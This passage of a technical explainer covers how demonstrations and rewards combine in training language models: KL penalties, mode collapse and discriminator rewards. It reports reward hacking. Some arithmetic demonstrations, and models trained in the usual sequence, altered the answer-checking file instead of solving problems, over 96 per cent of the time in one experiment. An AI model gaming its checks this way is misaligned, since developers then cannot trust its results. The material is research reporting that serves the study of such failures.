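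They preferred the average shortfall and found that minimising it takes only one round of planning. A policy's shortfall under a reward is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value. The best achievable value doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks, so minimising the average shortfall means maximising the policy's average value over the candidate rewards. Value is linear in the reward, so this equals the policy's value under the average reward, which they call the *centroid*, and the learner can plan for that reward alone.

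The set of candidate rewards is unbounded, so averaging them requires a boundary. A cube, the obvious choice, favours some policies. Lazzati and Metelli reshaped the boundary to assign the same volume of rewards to every policy an expert might demonstrate. They derived a formula for the average, or centroid, and an algorithm that estimates it from recordings alone.

The centroid averages the rewards that fit the recordings without favoring any of them, but it can't recover preferences the recordings leave out. Suppose the recordings contain one clear situation, in which the expert picks the right lane. The cube is adequate for this example because, with a single choice, it treats all five positions alike. Among the rewards in the cube that make the right lane best, the average reward is 0.67 for the right lane and −0.17 for each of the other positions. If roadworks then close the right lane,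 the middle lane, the left lane and both shoulders tie under the centroid, so a learner that broke the tie at random would end up on a shoulder half the time.

The two penalties would rule out the shoulders. Lazzati and Metelli's formulation allows such a rule because it lets the designer limit some cost in the new environment. The middle and left lanes would still tie. To break the tie, the learner would need to see the expert drive with the right lane blocked, or to assume that the expert ranks lanes in the same order everywhere.

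### One reward cannot single out two experts

A reward with only one best policy can single out at most one of two experts who behave differently, such as Judah and colleagues' two drivers. To single out each of the 11,664 penalty-free policies in the ten situations, a teacher would need a different reward for each policy and would have to know which reward to use.

The counterexamples don't refute this part of the claim. Judah and colleagues' argument concerns how much information a reward contains about a particular expert. It doesn't rule out rewards that leave only one policy, which plainly exist for deterministic experts. The copying reward contains the expert's whole policy, and the log-policy reward contains the expert's probabilities. The lane bonuses contain a fact about the expert that a teacher could have shown with two recordings instead.

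Sometimes the missing fact is small, such as where on the track the second cart-pole expert balanced the pole. A teacher who knew the spot could have written that expert's full reward in one line, and demonstrations would have added much less. Abbeel and Ng, however, could not have written the full reward for their own driving.

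## Does the argument carry over to language models?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt and the text written so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict text from a huge collection. Then they usually use imitation learning to train it on example answers, and finish with reinforcement learning on a score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, call this order the standard recipe for combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

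The score is often a *verifiable reward*, which a program can compute by checking the model's output. It might be 1 if a maths answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. For work that no program can check, such as essays, developers may use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model uses to mark the work.

Many answers earn full reward, just as many driving policies avoid every penalty. A bug fix that changes one line passes the same tests as one that replaces the whole function. The acceptable answers are all correct, and the examples show which kind of correct answer the developers want. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that if a prompt has at least two correct answers, infinitely many policies earn the highest possible reward. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among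 all of them.

### A penalty for drifting

SHAIL checks its policy against the recordings throughout training. In the usual sequence for language models, the examples have no direct role once reinforcement learning begins, and their influence survives only in the model they produced. To preserve that influence, developers can keep a copy of the model as the *reference policy*, π_ref, and penalise the trained policy π for moving away from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

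KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over *y* of π(*y*) log( π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ),

where *y* is a complete answer to a given prompt. It is zero if both policies give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. If *r*(*y*) is the reward and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty, training aims to maximise

J(π) = E[ *r*(*y*) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy is

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp( *r*(*y*)/β ) / Z,

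where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange:

*r*(*y*) = β log( π\*(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ) + β log Z.

Substituting this for the reward in J(π) cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only maximiser. If π_ref gave every answer the same probability, this would be a learner with an entropy bonus.

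Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives

π\*(*y*₁) / π\*(*y*₂) = [ π_ref(*y*₁) / π_ref(*y*₂) ] × exp( [ *r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂) ] / β ).

If two answers earn the same reward, the second factor is 1, and the answers keep the proportions they had in the reference policy.

Suppose a question has three correct answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. Wrong answers make up the other 0.58. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, each correct answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.39, and then every probability is divided by their new total, 3.68.

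| Answer | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| C (correct) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| All wrong answers | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |

A stays three times as likely as B, no matter how weak the penalty is. The probability of C cannot exceed 0.02/0.42, or about 5 per cent. If the developers wanted answers like C, they would have to make C more common in the reference policy, for instance by adding examples of it.

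Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(*r*(*y*)/β) as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. In Syed and Schapire's value-based prior, by contrast, the reward was the prior and the demonstrations were the evidence.

The value of β is hard to interpret by itself. Dymetman shows that if a share *a* of the reference policy's answers is correct and the developer wants a share μ, then

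β = 1 / [ log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − *a*)/*a* ) ].

To get 90 per cent correct in the example, β has to be about 0.40. If the reference policy is correct only 10 per cent of the time, β has to be 0.23 to reach the same 90 per cent. The same β can therefore change a model's answers to one prompt much more than its answers to another.

### Which correct answer does training reach?

A learner may stay near its starting policy even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and studied which of the many correct policies the models reached. They prove that, under simplified conditions, training ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence. That policy would again give the three answers probabilities of 71, 24 and 5 per cent.

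The researchers tested the idea on a small network that had to say whether handwritten digits were even or odd. It could answer with any digit of the right kind, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothes, and they measured how much of that skill it lost. One version learned from a reward for correct answers, and another from labels that followed one arbitrary choice among the correct answers. At similar accuracy on the digits, the reward-trained version forgot less about clothes.

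Forgetting depended on how far training moved the policy, whichever method was used. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In experiments with a language model of 3 billion parameters, it accounted for 71 per cent. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers, training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

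Staying close to the starting model helps a teacher who wants a particular style only if the model already has that style. Arbitrary labels moved the network far from where it started, but good examples have to do the same when the expert's way of answering is rare in the original model.

The theorem treats training as a cycle of sampling answers from the model, keeping the correct ones and refitting the model to them. Ordinary gradient steps can give a different result. Suppose a model has four adjustable scores, one each for the correct answers A, B and C and one for all wrong answers together, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A gradient step on the expected reward raises each correct answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability, so A's score initially rises three times as fast as B's. When 99 per cent of answers are correct, A has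 a probability of 94 per cent, B has 4 per cent and C has 0.6 per cent.

Nothing in the reward favours A, and the calculation involves no sampling error. The idealised method that Müller and colleagues analysed would have kept the original proportions because it corrects for the difference in speed. The starting model influences the outcome under both methods, but ordinary gradient steps turn a moderate preference into a near certainty.

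### Why models lose variety

Researchers often measure variety with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that can approach a problem in several ways gains more from extra attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that pass@k fell after reinforcement learning, both with the usual KL penalty and with none. With the usual penalty, the model's solutions converged on a single style. Reversing the divergence to KL(π_ref ‖ π) preserved several styles.

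GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself often favours policies with little variety. When answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy, and these can be extremely uneven for long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens in one answer is 1 per cent less likely than its counterpart in another, the first answer is about 23,000 times less likely overall.

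When rewards differ, a low β exaggerates the difference. Suppose a rubric scores A at 1 and B at 1.01. With β = 0.5, A is still 2.9 times as likely as B. With β = 0.001, a strength that some developers use, B becomes more than 7,000 times as likely as A. A marker's slight preference for one style could therefore decide nearly every answer.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the reward for good answers that are rare in the reference policy. With β = 0.5, adding 0.55 points to B's reward and 1.35 to C's would give each correct answer a probability of 31 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues improved both quality and variety this way, in language models and in models that design molecules. They found that reversing the divergence did not reliably fix the problem, because a weak penalty of either kind tends to favour a narrow set of answers. Evening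 out the proportions would suit a chemist looking for many different molecules, but it would remove a preference for A that a teacher had deliberately built into the examples.

Another cause is that the model may be unable to represent the ideal mixture, as Dymetman explains. If β is 0.01, a policy that keeps A, B and C in their original proportions and makes no mistakes scores 0.9913, while one that always gives A scores 0.9880. A gain of half a percentage point in accuracy would outweigh this difference. If the model can produce one answer more reliably than the whole mixture, training will favour that answer.

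Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three symbols that are correct if the first and last match. The learner chose each symbol after seeing only the one before it, so it could not reliably match the last to the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were correct. With β = 0.1, the trained learner gave 97 per cent of its probability to a single correct sequence, which repeated one symbol three times. Other policies with the same restriction were much closer to the ideal mixture, but they were less accurate and scored worse on the objective.

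In larger models, the loss of variety may eventually damage accuracy too. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families on reasoning problems with five common methods, two of which included a penalty for drifting. Accuracy improved and then fell abruptly under all five. The researchers attribute the fall to the models losing all but one of their strategies and argue that no fixed penalty can always prevent this.

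Part of the argument treats each strategy as having a single reward. Suppose two equally common strategies succeed 99 and 95 per cent of the time, and β is 0.01. A learner that had to choose between whole strategies would make the better one about 55 times as likely as the other, but a learner that could drop individual wrong answers would keep the two in a ratio of 99 to 95. The amount of variety the objective removes therefore depends on how finely the model can separate good answers from bad ones.

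Huang and colleagues had more success when they prompted the model with several solution methods for each problem and added a term to keep any one method from dominating. Their approach beat the alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points and did not collapse in their tests.

### Where the parallel breaks

Judah and colleagues used one expert at a time and took that expert's policy as the target. The examples for a language model seldom come from one person. Damani and colleagues used stories by many Reddit users, bug fixes by many programmers and arithmetic solutions by another AI model, o4-mini. Matching the proportions in a group's work is different from copying one expert. If 60 per cent of writers used bullet points, a model that matched them would use bullet points in 60 per cent of its answers, even though each writer might always or never use them.

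The developer may also want the model to do better than the examples. About a tenth of the arithmetic solutions cheated by changing the test instead of solving the problem. SHAIL would push the model to keep this behaviour, because it gives the demonstrations priority. A KL penalty trades agreement with the reference policy against reward, and a weak penalty gives the reward priority in almost every conflict.

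In practice, reinforcement learning can improve on the reference policy only to a limited extent. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the penalty excludes any answer that the reference policy gives zero probability. Language models usually give every token some probability, but a long answer can still be so improbable that the model never produces it in training, so the reward cannot reinforce it.

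Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most practical methods include one. It is common when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may otherwise exploit errors in that model. This risk is smaller with verifiable rewards, and some developers drop the penalty because they think it hinders long chains of reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without it and still saw little forgetting.

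At the largest scale, a KL penalty may be needed to keep training stable. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters, where the reward rose steadily with the penalty, but variety collapsed and the reward eventually crashed without it. The penalty does not guarantee stability, since one of the five methods that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments also used one.

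*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results. The penalty for drifting from the original model preserves useful variety if that model is already capable, but keeps training close to bad answers if it is weak. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often changed little compared with stopping training once the model had drifted a certain distance.

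### Using demonstrations during reinforcement learning

A reference policy is an indirect way to preserve what the examples taught. Damani and colleagues compared it with a method that keeps using the examples throughout reinforcement learning. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the examples from the model's answers. The model's reward is

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's probability that the answer is an example).

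A wrong answer gets no reward, even if it closely resembles the human demonstrations. Correct answers would otherwise all get the same reward, but those that resemble the demonstrations get more.

The first task was to fix bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 training examples. The model trained by reinforcement learning on the tests alone produced accurate fixes but often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. The model trained by imitation alone made small edits that often failed the tests. The combined method raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, similar to training on the tests alone, and its edits were about as small as those of human programmers. All the reinforcement learning in this task started from a general model that had not trained on the examples, so the results don't show how well the usual sequence would have preserved the examples' style.

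For stories, the learners did start from a model trained on examples. Another model scored each story by comparing it with a human one. Stories from the learner trained on that score alone won slightly more comparisons than those from the combined method, but more than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories. The combined method raised the win rate from 2 to 22 per cent and stayed closer to the human mixture of styles. A stronger KL penalty also made the stories more like human ones, but even the strongest penalty tested did this less effectively than the discriminator, and it reduced the gains in quality.

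The discriminator worked better on summaries of plot, style and tone than on the full stories. Given the full text, it relied heavily on length, which made training unstable. The developer therefore still has to decide which features of the examples matter.

The arithmetic task was the hardest test for the KL penalty because the model could earn the reward by altering the file that checked its answer. When Damani and colleagues trained the usual sequence with β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the model cheated more than 96 per cent of the time at every setting. With the combined method, it cheated 1 per cent of the time, and genuine accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

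The size of the penalty partly explains the failure. Suppose the reference policy cheats in a tenth of its answers, as the examples did. A policy that always cheats, but keeps the relative probabilities of the cheating answers the same, has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from the reference policy. With β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.023 points, compared with a reward of 1 on every problem. The discriminator can respond more strongly, because a sudden increase in cheating makes the model's answers easy to recognise. In the experiment, cheating briefly increased early in training and then fell almost to zero.

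These results support using a score for correctness and demonstrations for style, as long as the learner keeps using the demonstrations. They come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each task had at least 15,000 training examples. Judah and colleagues hoped a written reward would reduce the number of demonstrations a teacher had to provide, but this experiment does not test that.

### When nobody knows which answer is wanted

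Sometimes a developer has no examples that show which correct answer a user would prefer. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that a varied policy is then the sensible response to uncertainty about the reward. Their method samples a group of answers, finds the best score in the group under each of several possible reward functions, and averages those scores.

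Suppose 70 per cent of users want a short answer and 30 per cent want a long one, and the model gives two answers to each. If it writes a short answer with probability *p*, the chance that a user gets the preferred length is

0.7 × [ 1 − (1 − *p*)² ] + 0.3 × [ 1 − *p*² ].

This is highest at *p* = 0.7, where it equals 0.79. A model that always wrote short answers would satisfy only 70 per cent of users. No ordinary reward could single out the mixture at *p* = 0.7, just as none could single out the driver's randomising between lanes.

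In a test on maths problems, the researchers used four reward functions, each requiring a correct answer within a different range of lengths. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The new method produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of overall accuracy. In another test, eight judges marked each answer, and the learner had no information about which of them were reliable. The new method performed better than ordinary training when six, three or one of the eight were correct.

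The developer still has to supply the reward functions and their weights. In the example with two lengths, the model writes 70 per cent short answers because the developer specified that 70 per cent of users want them. The developer could estimate that number from a sample of answers that users had chosen.
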